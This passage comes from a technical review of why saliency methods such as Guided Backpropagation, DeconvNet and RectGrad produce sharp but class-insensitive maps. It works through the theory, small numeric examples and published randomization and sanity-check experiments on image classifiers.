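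2. The filters point in every direction equally often, so their average is also 0. But the forward gate keeps only filters that have a positive dot product with the patch. Among these, the parts at right angles to the patch cancel out, while the parts along the patch are all positive. The average, counting blocked filters as 0, is E[1[w · y > 0] · w] = c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector.
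3. The output weights and the filters are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖. With enough filters, the sum is close to N times this, which is a copy of the patch.
4. Each pixel belongs to several patches (nine, for a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time). Adding up the overlapping copies gives the whole image.

Each class has different output weights, but they all come from the same distribution. The two averages are therefore the same for every class, and the maps approach the same image.

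The last step is approximate because it ignores border pixels, which belong to fewer patches, and treats all patches as vectors of equal length. But in real photographs, a patch of dark shadow is much shorter than a patch of bright sky. The formula divides each patch by its length, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). We therefore expect the map to preserve the pattern within each patch better than the differences in brightness between patches.

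For example, suppose a patch has two pixels and the network has eight filters pointing in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Each filter feeds two units, one with an output weight of 1 and the other −1. For the patch (2, 1), the filters with a positive dot product are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1).

| Method | What it adds up | Map for the patch (2, 1) | Map for the patch (1, 2) |
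|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Active filters, times 1 and times −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | All filters, times 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Active filters, times 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Only Guided Backpropagation follows the patch. The table would be the same for a second class with the opposite output weight at every unit, even though all evidence for one class would be evidence against the other.

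### Why the gradient gives noise

The contributions to the gradient cancel exactly in this example, but in a random network they cancel only on average. The gradient keeps the forward gate and passes both positive and negative signals, so the output weights average to 0, and so do the contributions. DeconvNet removes the negative signals but has no forward gate, so the filters average to 0 instead. In both cases only random variation remains, and Nie and colleagues show that the maps approach Gaussian noise.

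In a Guided Backpropagation map, the picture grows in proportion to the number of filters, N, and the noise only in proportion to √N. Going from 100 filters to 10,000 therefore makes the picture ten times clearer relative to the noise. Adding filters doesn't make the gradient map clearer, because that map has no such picture.

A noisy attribution map is correct for a network with random weights, because the network's logit responds randomly to small changes in the pixels. A clear picture of a cat would misrepresent this response.

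### Small filters and max-pooling

Nie and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of filters needed. It grows with p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the error in the averaged filter. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters. A fully connected unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, so the bound for the same error is about 15 million units. Convolutional networks redraw images easily because each filter has to reproduce only a small patch.

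DeconvNet needs max-pooling to do the same. In each pooling window, the whole backward signal goes to the unit with the largest activation, and that unit is usually active. Pooling therefore keeps the signal away from most inactive units, as the missing forward gate would, and DeconvNet behaves much like Guided Backpropagation. But when every unit in a window is inactive, pooling still selects one, and DeconvNet passes its signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures.

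The result also holds for deeper networks with random weights. Nie and colleagues show that the signals arriving at the first convolutional layer are approximately independent, with a mean of 0, so they can replace the output weights in the proof. The layers above determine which of these signals are positive, but the last ReLU in the backward pass always discards the negative ones, and the first layer's filters reconstruct the patches.

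### What training changes

Trained filters point in only some directions. Those in the first layer of an image network respond mostly to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and contributes little to the map. Higher layers block more patches. The map therefore recovers only part of the image, and the convolutional layers determine which parts remain.

Nie and colleagues give a separate argument for why the map barely depends on the class. They plotted the distributions of the weights entering two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16, and both were bell curves of very similar shape. From this they infer that every unit in the layer would produce nearly the same map. A class's map is a positive mixture of these unit maps, so after rescaling it would be the same for every class.

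This is the weakest step in the argument. It rests on a comparison of only two units, and units with identical histograms of weights can still respond to completely different things, since shuffling a unit's weights doesn't change the histogram. The conclusion may still be right, because the proof for random networks shows that even unrelated weights can produce the same picture. But for trained networks, the evidence comes more from the experiments than from the theory.

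### Tests of the explanation

Nie and colleagues first gave a photograph of a tabby cat to two networks with random weights, one with 256 convolutional filters of 7 × 7 pixels and the other with 4,096 fully connected units. Only Guided Backpropagation on the convolutional network produced a recognizable cat. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller, 64 × 64 image, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made DeconvNet's map recognizable but had little effect on the gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps. In a VGG-16 with random weights, which is much deeper and has pooling, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the photograph's fine details, while the gradient map was still noise.

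They then measured how much the maps depend on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and the pixel-by-pixel distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other methods, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps differed slightly more between classes than Guided Backpropagation's. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeated the comparison on ImageNet with one fixed pair of classes and also found far larger distances for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet.

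A small distance between the maps for different classes is strong evidence that they don't depend on the class, but a large distance does little to show that they explain the class well. The gradient's maps were also far apart in the random network, which hasn't learned any classes, because two patterns of unrelated noise are very different.

In another test, Nie and colleagues changed the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly, in the direction that most increased the network's error, until VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. We would expect this if those two methods redraw the image, since the image had hardly changed. The change in the gradient map is harder to interpret. Gradient maps can differ greatly between images that look identical, so this one might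 have changed even if the prediction had not. A second alteration of the same size that left the prediction at "panda" would have tested this.

One experiment combined trained and random weights in a single VGG-16 to find out which layers shape the map. With trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it, each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the last convolutional block, training the fully connected layers, which turn features into classes, made almost no difference.

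They also randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained. A random first layer made the map blurry. A random middle layer gave a clean map with a lot of background, and a random layer in the last convolutional block gave a clean map without it. The early layers therefore affect the map's appearance most. The maps resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, except that the trained network also removes some of the background.

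In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested the role of the backward ReLU more directly by changing only whether a method discards negative signals. Removing the sign check from Guided Backpropagation gives the ordinary gradient. For RectGrad, they compared the usual threshold on a · R with a threshold on its absolute value, which lets strong negative signals through.

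The "correlation" column below compares the maps for a trained VGG-16's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, where 1 means that their edges follow the same pattern. The other columns show results from a pointing game on photographs with several kinds of object. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the right object. The restricted version uses the top class's map for every class, so a method whose maps depend on the class should do worse.

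| Method | Negative signals | Correlation | Hits (%) | Hits, restricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Blocked | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Gradient | Passed | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | Blocked | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, absolute value | Passed if strong | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |

Using the wrong class's map lowers the hit rate by only 1.2 points for both Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, compared with 7.6 points for the gradient and 5.7 for the altered RectGrad. RectGrad's threshold removes far more of the signal than Guided Backpropagation does, but its maps are no more specific to the class. Altering RectGrad to let strong negative signals through makes its maps more specific to the class and also raises the hit rate by about 8 points.

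The gradient is not fully specific to the class either. Its correlation of 0.44 is well above 0, and Khakzar and colleagues saw many images whose gradient maps looked alike for different classes. This may partly explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi, who judged a handful of pictures by eye, concluded that gradient maps hardly change with the class.

### Alignment with the input

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) agree that these maps come to resemble the input but interpret the resemblance differently. In their view, a map shows the input information the network uses for its decision, and people are wrong to read it as a score for each pixel.

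Zheng and colleagues' theory covers Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and two related methods that pass on only positive contributions. They wanted one explanation for all four. One of the two related methods is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had given a separate explanation for it, but that explanation doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues' theory doesn't cover DeconvNet, because DeconvNet lets signals through inactive units.

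They call the shared mechanism the negative filtering rule. Such a rule removes some terms from the ordinary backward step, and removing them must increase the dot product between the resulting signal and the activations of the layer below. In a layer without biases, this dot product equals the sum of the importance scores, a · R, in the layer above. The four-unit network's scores are 4, −3, 0 and 0.5, which sum to 1.5. Guided Backpropagation drops the −3, which raises the sum to 4.5.

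Zheng and colleagues also count RectGrad as a negative filtering rule, but it meets the definition only when the scores it drops add up to a negative number. A positive threshold removes positive scores as well. If the four-unit network had no second unit, for example, its scores would add up to 4.5, and a threshold of 1 would reduce the sum to 4.

To measure how closely a map follows the input, they use the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the map is a brighter or dimmer copy of the input and 0 if the two are at right angles. These are the values for the four-unit network at the input (2, 1):

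| Method | Signal at the input | Alignment with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5) | 0.60 |
| DeconvNet | (−1, 3.5) | 0.18 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 0.5) | 0.98 |
| RectGrad, τ = 1 | (2, 0) | 0.89 |

Their first theorem generalizes the image-recovery result. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, the map from any negative filtering rule is approximately the input, once both are scaled to the same length. The weights no longer have to come from a normal distribution, but only have to average 0 and be isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely.

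The second theorem applies to deeper networks, where the backward signal is no longer independent of the activations. If the filters are equally long and at right angles to each other, a signal that arrives at the hidden layer proportional to the units' activations always gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a signal with random, independent entries does. For example, take the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the input (3, 1), which give activations of 3 and 1. The signal (3, 1) gives the map (3, 1), with an alignment of 1, while the signal (1, 1) gives the map (1, 1), with an alignment of 0.89.

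From this, Zheng and colleagues infer that filtering in a high layer makes the signal more like the activations below it, which improves the alignment in the next layer, and so on down to the pixels. The theorem supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because it compares a perfectly aligned signal with a random one, and signals in a real network lie somewhere in between.

In a test of the cascade on VGG-16, replacing the ordinary backward rule one layer at a time, starting from the top, increased the map's alignment with the input. The alignment rose further in a random network than in a trained one, as we would expect from the theorems. The random network's filters were nearly at right angles to each other and almost equal in length, more so than the trained network's.

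Zheng and colleagues next compared three ways of drawing random weights. Weights spread evenly around a ring, which are isotropic but not normally distributed, worked about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which are not isotropic, gave clearly lower alignment and distorted colours. Zheng and colleagues treat the ring result as evidence against the earlier theory of Nie and colleagues, which they say predicts that normally distributed weights should do best. But Nie and colleagues had only proved that such weights are sufficient for recovery, which leaves open how well other weights work, so the ring experiment extends their result more than it contradicts it.

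Replacing weights in the upper layers with random ones had left the maps largely intact, but the third comparison set most of those weights to zero, which removed much of the maps' content. The maps therefore stay the same only as long as the upper layers pass back enough varied signals.

### Does the map show what the network used?

In both accounts, the maps are sharp because discarding negative signals and keeping only active units pulls the map toward the input, almost completely in a random network and only partly in a trained one. Both also treat the map's values as unreliable measures of each pixel's importance. But Nie and colleagues consider the picture essentially unrelated to the decision, while Zheng and colleagues think it shows what the decision was based on.

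Zheng and colleagues' best evidence comes from the parts of the picture that are missing from a trained network's map. For one photograph of a bird, the map kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches. When Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from the activations of a middle layer, the branches reappeared but the colours did not. They conclude that the network discards colour in its lower layers and background in its higher ones. This is useful information about the network, and it is compatible with Nie and colleagues' description of patches that the convolutional layers filter out.

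However, information can get through a network without affecting its answer. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals activate units in the upper layers, so both can appear in the map for "cat", even though the dog isn't a reason for that answer.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the most active 10 percent of a layer's units or the least active 10 percent, excluding units that were off. For high layers, the two maps were practically the same. The researchers use this result to reject an earlier suggestion that the maps resist randomization because a few large activations dominate the network. The result also means that a map from a high layer can't show which of these units mattered to the decision.

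They also rescaled each Guided Backpropagation map to the original image's range of values and fed it back into the network, a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They then compared the evidence for the class with the evidence from the original image. The score is 1 if the evidence in the last layer is unchanged, 0 if it has changed by as much as its original total, and negative if it has changed by more.

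The scores formed two separate groups, one above zero and one below. The network was more likely to have classified images in the upper group correctly. The same measure was less closely related to accuracy when Zheng and colleagues erased the lowest-scoring pixels from the photograph instead of using the map as an image.

They then used four methods to plant hidden triggers in networks, so that adding the trigger to an image changes the predicted class. The maps highlighted all four kinds of trigger. When the network was given only the map, two of the triggers still changed the predicted class, but the other two, which depend more on the rest of the image, did not.

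These results show that a map can preserve enough of an image for a network to recognize it. A good line drawing would do the same, and the image-recovery theory predicts that the maps resemble line drawings. Much lower scores for maps from a network with random weights, or for maps for the wrong class, would strengthen the support for Zheng and colleagues' interpretation, but their paper reports neither comparison.

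### The class information that survives

The maps for two classes are similar but not identical, and Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the differences are informative. They trained VGG-16 on photographs with several kinds of object, computed a Guided Backpropagation map for each object's class, and compared the maps in pairs. The maps in each pair were zero at almost exactly the same pixels, but their average values differed by up to 80 percent of the larger average, a difference that the usual colour scaling hides.

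The finding is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theory. For trained networks, they approximate each class's map as the same picture multiplied by a number that depends on the class. Two such maps would have different averages but zeros in the same places. For example, the average of (1, 2, 3) is 80 percent lower than that of (5, 10, 15), but both rank the pixels identically and look the same after rescaling. A difference in averages therefore doesn't show that either map distinguishes a cat's pixels from a dog's.

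Gu and Tresp's enhanced version of the method looks for differences that remain after rescaling. It divides each map by the sum of its values, separately for red, green and blue, then subtracts one map from the other and sets negative results to zero:

enhanced map for class k = max(0, sₖ/|sₖ| − sₘ/|sₘ|)

Here sₖ and sₘ are one colour channel of the maps for classes k and m, and |s| is the sum of a channel's values. The following example has four pixels and one channel.

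| Pixel | Cat map | Dog map | Cat, rescaled | Dog, rescaled | Enhanced map for "cat" | Enhanced map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes what the two maps share and leaves the pixels that matter relatively more to one class. The result explains why the network preferred one class to the other, which is closer to explaining a prediction than a map of a single logit.

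Gu and Tresp tested the enhanced maps on photographs altered to fool the network. Ordinary Guided Backpropagation produced the same outlines before and after the alteration. The enhanced map of a vulture highlighted its head when the network was right and its wings when the network mistook it for a kite. When they disturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest in the altered photographs, the pixels chosen by the enhanced maps restored more of the network's accuracy than those chosen by the other methods. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it depends on how the network responds.

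The image-recovery proof also suggests why the maps may still contain some class information. The recovery is exact only with infinitely many filters. With a finite number, each map contains a small remainder that depends on the class's output weights, and subtracting one class's map from another's isolates it. This remainder is noise in a random network, but in a trained network it may contain real evidence about the class, as Gu and Tresp's results suggest.

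But an enhanced map looks equally bright whether the two original maps differed by half or by one percent, so a viewer can't tell how much class information the originals contained. Subtraction, like multiplying by a Grad-CAM map, can't restore evidence that the backward ReLU removed. Sixt and colleagues object similarly to subtracting maps in layer-wise relevance propagation, which they find makes the maps more specific to the class but doesn't fix the underlying fault.

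A method can also produce clear pictures without discarding negative signals. The softened ReLU rule from Satkiewicz and colleagues passes signals of both signs. They used it to change photographs toward a chosen class by computing a map, adding it to the image, and repeating this ten times. When they did the same with the ordinary gradient, it mostly produced patterns that looked like noise. The softened rule produced recognizable features of the chosen class, such as an ostrich's neck, eyes and beak in photographs that contained no ostrich, so it does more than redraw its input.

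The changes still built on shapes already in the photograph. The softened rule also often did worse than the gradient on a numerical test of how much the result depends on the class. Satkiewicz and colleagues think this may be because different classes share visual features. That is plausible, but it means that recognizable pictures and low similarity between classes are separate goals, even for a rule that keeps the negative signals.

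## Do the maps change when the network is randomized?

A network's predictions depend on its learned weights, so a map that explains those predictions should depend on them too. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea in 2018. The weight randomization test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and the label randomization test trains a second network on shuffled labels. They reasoned that a map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network or understand what it learned from its data.

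### Replacing the weights

The main version of the weight test, called cascading randomization, works down from the logits:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers, leave the other layers alone, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no learned weights are left.
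4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. The cascade ruins the network's predictions at its first step, while the single-layer version shows which layers a map depends on.

To illustrate the first step of the cascade, suppose we replace the four-unit network's output weights, (2, −1, 3, 0.5), with the random values (−1, 2, 1, −1). At the input (2, 1), the activations stay the same, but every backward signal changes. The last column gives the cosine similarity of the two maps.

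| Method | Map with the original output weights | Map with random output weights | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input | (2, −0.5) | (2, 1) | 0.76 |
| DeconvNet | (−1, 3.5) | (1, 3) | 0.83 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 0.86 |
| RectGrad, τ = 1, before multiplying by the input | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.71 |

The gradient changes most when the network is randomized. Multiplying it by the input more than doubles the similarity between the original and randomized maps, because both gradients are multiplied by the same input. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals, which here pass down through positive weights, so both of its maps have to be positive. One random draw on two features isn't evidence about real networks, but the gradient also changes more than Guided Backpropagation in large networks.

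The largest network Adebayo and colleagues tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomized it in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and trained both on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

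They measured similarity in four ways:

- **Rank correlation of absolute values** compares how two maps order the pixels by strength, ignoring sign.
- **Rank correlation with signs** treats strong negative values as the lowest in the order.
- **SSIM** compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows of the two maps.
- **HOG correlation** compares histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture.

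To check the scale of these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means that two maps are more similar to each other than a map is to noise.

### Shuffling the labels

The label randomization test compares two networks with the same architecture and training images. One learns from the correct labels and the other from shuffled labels, in which a picture of a 3 might be labeled a 7. The experimenters train the second network until it gets more than 95 percent of the shuffled training labels right. It can do this only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenters then compute maps for the same test images with both networks.

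Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map of a scan looks the same whether the network learned the real diagnoses or the random ones, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. They ran this random-label test on the two smaller networks with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### What changed in each map

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
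|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still gave positive values to most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Kept the shapes in the image but not the signs | Kept the digit, with many signs changed |

Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed in the weight test, which is unsurprising because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail.

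The paper's conclusion about Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those from Guided Backpropagation, and both methods scored among the highest of those plotted. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and coarse, which probably raises their SSIM even if the bright region moves, but the paper does not investigate this.

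The choice of measure matters even more for gradient × input. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A four-pixel example shows how the two correlations can disagree. Suppose the pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every gradient is either 1 or −1:

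- The trained network's gradients are (1, −1, 1, −1), so the map is (1, −2, 3, −4).
- The random network's gradients are (1, 1, −1, −1), so the map is (1, 2, −3, −4).

The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2. A heatmap of absolute values would look the same for both networks, even though two of the four pixels each support the class in one network and count against it in the other. The shared picture comes from the input image, as the random-vector experiment showed.

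Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds these results. If they are right, the measurements are still correct, but a failure proves less about a method.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without any training or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with maps of three photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. The most similar maps by SSIM came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least in the weight test.

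An edge detector can also seem to explain a prediction. It highlights a bird's outline, and a viewer who knows that the network predicted "bird" may assume the outline is the reason for the prediction.

They also erased everything except the edges from a photograph and recomputed the maps. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked similar to those of the full photograph. Most of the visible structure in these methods' maps therefore comes from the edges, although this doesn't show whether the classifier also relies on edges.

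To find out where the edges come from, they analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. It applies the filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the activations to get its output. Each pixel feeds nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine units are active. Neighbouring pixels in a flat part of the image have the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient, but at an edge the pattern can change, which can change the gradient.

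The effect appears in a single row of pixels with a three-weight filter, (−1, 2, 1). Each unit subtracts the pixel to its left, adds twice its own pixel, and adds the pixel to its right. The row continues unchanged at both ends.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-activation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
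| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bright and dark areas both have a gradient of 2, so the map doesn't distinguish them. Only the unit at position 5 is inactive, which changes the gradient at the three pixels it receives input from. The map therefore marks the edge, even though the filter could have been generated at random. It wouldn't mark an edge from dark to bright, because this filter would leave all the units active and the gradient would be 2 throughout.

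The derivation explains how the map from an untrained convolutional network can highlight edges, but not why Guided Backpropagation highlights them more than the gradient does. The network in the derivation adds up its activations with a weight of 1, so every backward signal is positive, Guided Backpropagation blocks nothing, and its map is identical to the gradient map. The two maps differ only when some output weights are negative, as in the random networks that Nie and colleagues analysed.

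### A bug in the original test

Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test in 2020 and got different maps for Guided Backpropagation. In a footnote, they report confirming a bug in the earlier implementation that had kept the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers.

The original claim that these maps do not change, however much of the network is random, is too strong. Nie and colleagues had already found that randomizing only the first layer of VGG-16 blurs the Guided Backpropagation map, which suggests that the method depends on at least that layer.

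One of the best-known illustrations may also be unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues showed two Guided Backpropagation maps of a child's skeletal X-ray, one from a network trained to estimate bone age and the other from the same network with all of its weights random. The maps were almost indistinguishable. If the same code made these maps, the bug could have caused the similarity, since the early layers were random too.

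The finding for the later layers still holds in the corrected test. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16, the network's Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same. The last layer turns features into logits, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network scored one class above another.

### Later layers, other classes and random signals

Sixt and colleagues tested many more methods, including DeconvNet, RectGrad and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They used a small CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 validation images.

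For each image, they first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. Most of the modified rules gave almost the same map for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1. The remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so the class clearly affected their maps. Their scores were still well above zero because both maps describe the same photograph.

The cascading test divided the methods into the same two groups on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, one group's maps had an SSIM close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized, while the other group's maps changed. Sixt and colleagues list DeconvNet and RectGrad among the methods that fail. Of the modified rules they tested, only DeepLIFT passed.

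These tests compare finished maps, so they don't show where on the way down a method loses information about the layers above. For this, Sixt and colleagues devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence:

1. Run the image through the trained network as usual.
2. Replace the backward signal at a chosen layer, usually the last, with random numbers from a normal distribution.
3. Send this signal down to the input using the method's own rule.
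4. Do the same with another set of random numbers.
5. At every layer on the way, compute the cosine similarity of the two signals.

Two long lists of independent random numbers are almost at right angles, so their similarity starts near 0. If it rises toward 1 as the signals pass down through the layers, they are converging on the same direction, and the signal from the upper layers matters less. In the four-unit table, the new output weights acted as a second random signal, and the last column showed this measurement for one layer.

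The researchers used five random vectors per image, and in convolutional layers they computed the similarity separately at each position. They ignored the jump at the end, where the signal has only three values per position, one for each colour, because short vectors line up more easily. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and one version of LRP. That version of LRP converged less on VGG-16 and produced noisier maps. The ordinary gradient and gradient × input didn't converge.

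The junco stayed visible after randomization because gradient × input multiplies by the input image as its final step, which puts the bird's shape in the map. Cosine similarity convergence measures the signal before this multiplication, so the last result is consistent with the visible junco.

### Why rules without negative numbers lose the class

Sixt and colleagues explained the convergence mathematically for some of these methods. The clearest case is the z⁺ rule, used in one version of LRP. It divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. For a given image, each layer's backward step therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

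Repeatedly multiplying by such matrices makes different signals alike. For example, suppose two signals start at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and pass through three layers in each of two networks. In one network, every layer has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). In the other, the rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1).

| Layers passed | Signals, no negative entries | Cosine similarity | Signals, one negative entry | Cosine similarity |
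|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.80 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.98 | (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 | (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 0 |

Without negative entries, each layer can only mix the columns of the matrices before it in positive amounts. The results stay inside the cone that those columns span, and the cone narrows with every layer. The matrix with a negative entry instead rotates both signals, so the angle between them never changes. But other matrices with negative entries can still converge, as several versions of LRP did in the experiments.

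The theorem states that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The sequence of matrices must have a limit, and that limit must not have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. If c is the single vector, the product has the form cγᵀ, and multiplying it by any signal v gives

cγᵀv = (γᵀv) · c

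The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the layers above can make the map brighter or darker or flip its sign, but they can't change which pixels stand out relative to others. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the signals became identical to within rounding error after seven steps when the matrices were non-negative.

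DeepLIFT is a good test of the explanation. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other where a weight is negative. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too.

They also examined a popular fix that uses a gradient-like rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule, or a close variant, in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed its maps, but mostly in the brightness of broad regions, while the fine detail stayed the same. Guided Grad-CAM has a similar weakness. A method's maps can therefore change visibly in the weight test even though the detail that makes them look convincing does not depend on the later layers.

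The theorem doesn't cover DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad. They propagate signals backward through each layer using its ordinary weights, some of which are negative, and their backward passes are not linear. Suppose signals of 3 and −2 arrive at an active unit. Guided Backpropagation passes 3 and 0 if they arrive separately, for a total of 3, but passes only 1 if they arrive together, so no single matrix can represent this step. The measured similarity of 0.99 is still evidence that these methods lose information, but for them it doesn't imply a rank-1 matrix. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a different kind of failure and explain it with Nie and colleagues' image-recovery analysis.

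### Does RectGrad escape?

Kim and colleagues had argued in 2019 that RectGrad keeps the sharpness of Guided Backpropagation without its insensitivity to the class. They gave two reasons why the image-recovery analysis shouldn't apply:

- RectGrad's threshold applies to activation times backward signal. The analysis assumes normally distributed quantities, and this product doesn't have a normal distribution.
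- The threshold is a percentile of each layer's scores, so it varies from layer to layer.

Both statements are true, but they show only that the proof doesn't cover RectGrad, which could still recover the image. At a threshold of zero, RectGrad uses the same product and is identical to Guided Backpropagation × input, so the product's distribution can't be enough to prevent recovery. A varying threshold doesn't prevent it either at percentiles where most layers have a threshold of zero. If RectGrad does avoid recovering the image at the 98th percentile, it must be because of how much it discards. Zheng and colleagues have since shown that recovery doesn't require normally distributed weights, which further weakens the argument from distributions.

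Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment modeled on the panda experiment of Nie and colleagues. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that the network misclassified them, then compared the maps before and after. RectGrad's maps often changed a great deal, and the researchers judged that only its maps matched the predicted classes. In the cases where RectGrad's maps barely changed, the other methods' maps barely changed either. The researchers concluded that RectGrad is at least as sensitive to the class as the alternatives.

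The test changes too many things to support this. An alteration that changes the network's prediction also changes its activations, especially in the upper layers, and RectGrad uses activations to select which signals to pass. With a threshold at the 98th percentile, few units pass, and small changes in the scores can replace many of them. Either effect could change the map even if the method is not sensitive to the class. As in the panda experiment, there was no control alteration that left the prediction unchanged. Explaining two classes for the same unaltered image is a more direct test, because the activations stay the same.

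Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad's maps don't depend on the later layers, which contradicts the claim. However, their paper describes the method as setting the lowest 98 percent of the gradient to zero. The published rule thresholds activation times gradient, and Kim and colleagues had rejected a threshold on the gradient alone. The description may be imprecise, but it leaves unclear which rule the experiments used.

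The difference could matter because, in the example Kim and colleagues used to choose their rule, a threshold on the backward signal alone keeps an inactive unit. If the software blocks inactive units before applying the threshold, both rules keep the same unit in that example. They would still disagree whenever a strongly active unit had a weak signal and a weakly active one had a strong signal.

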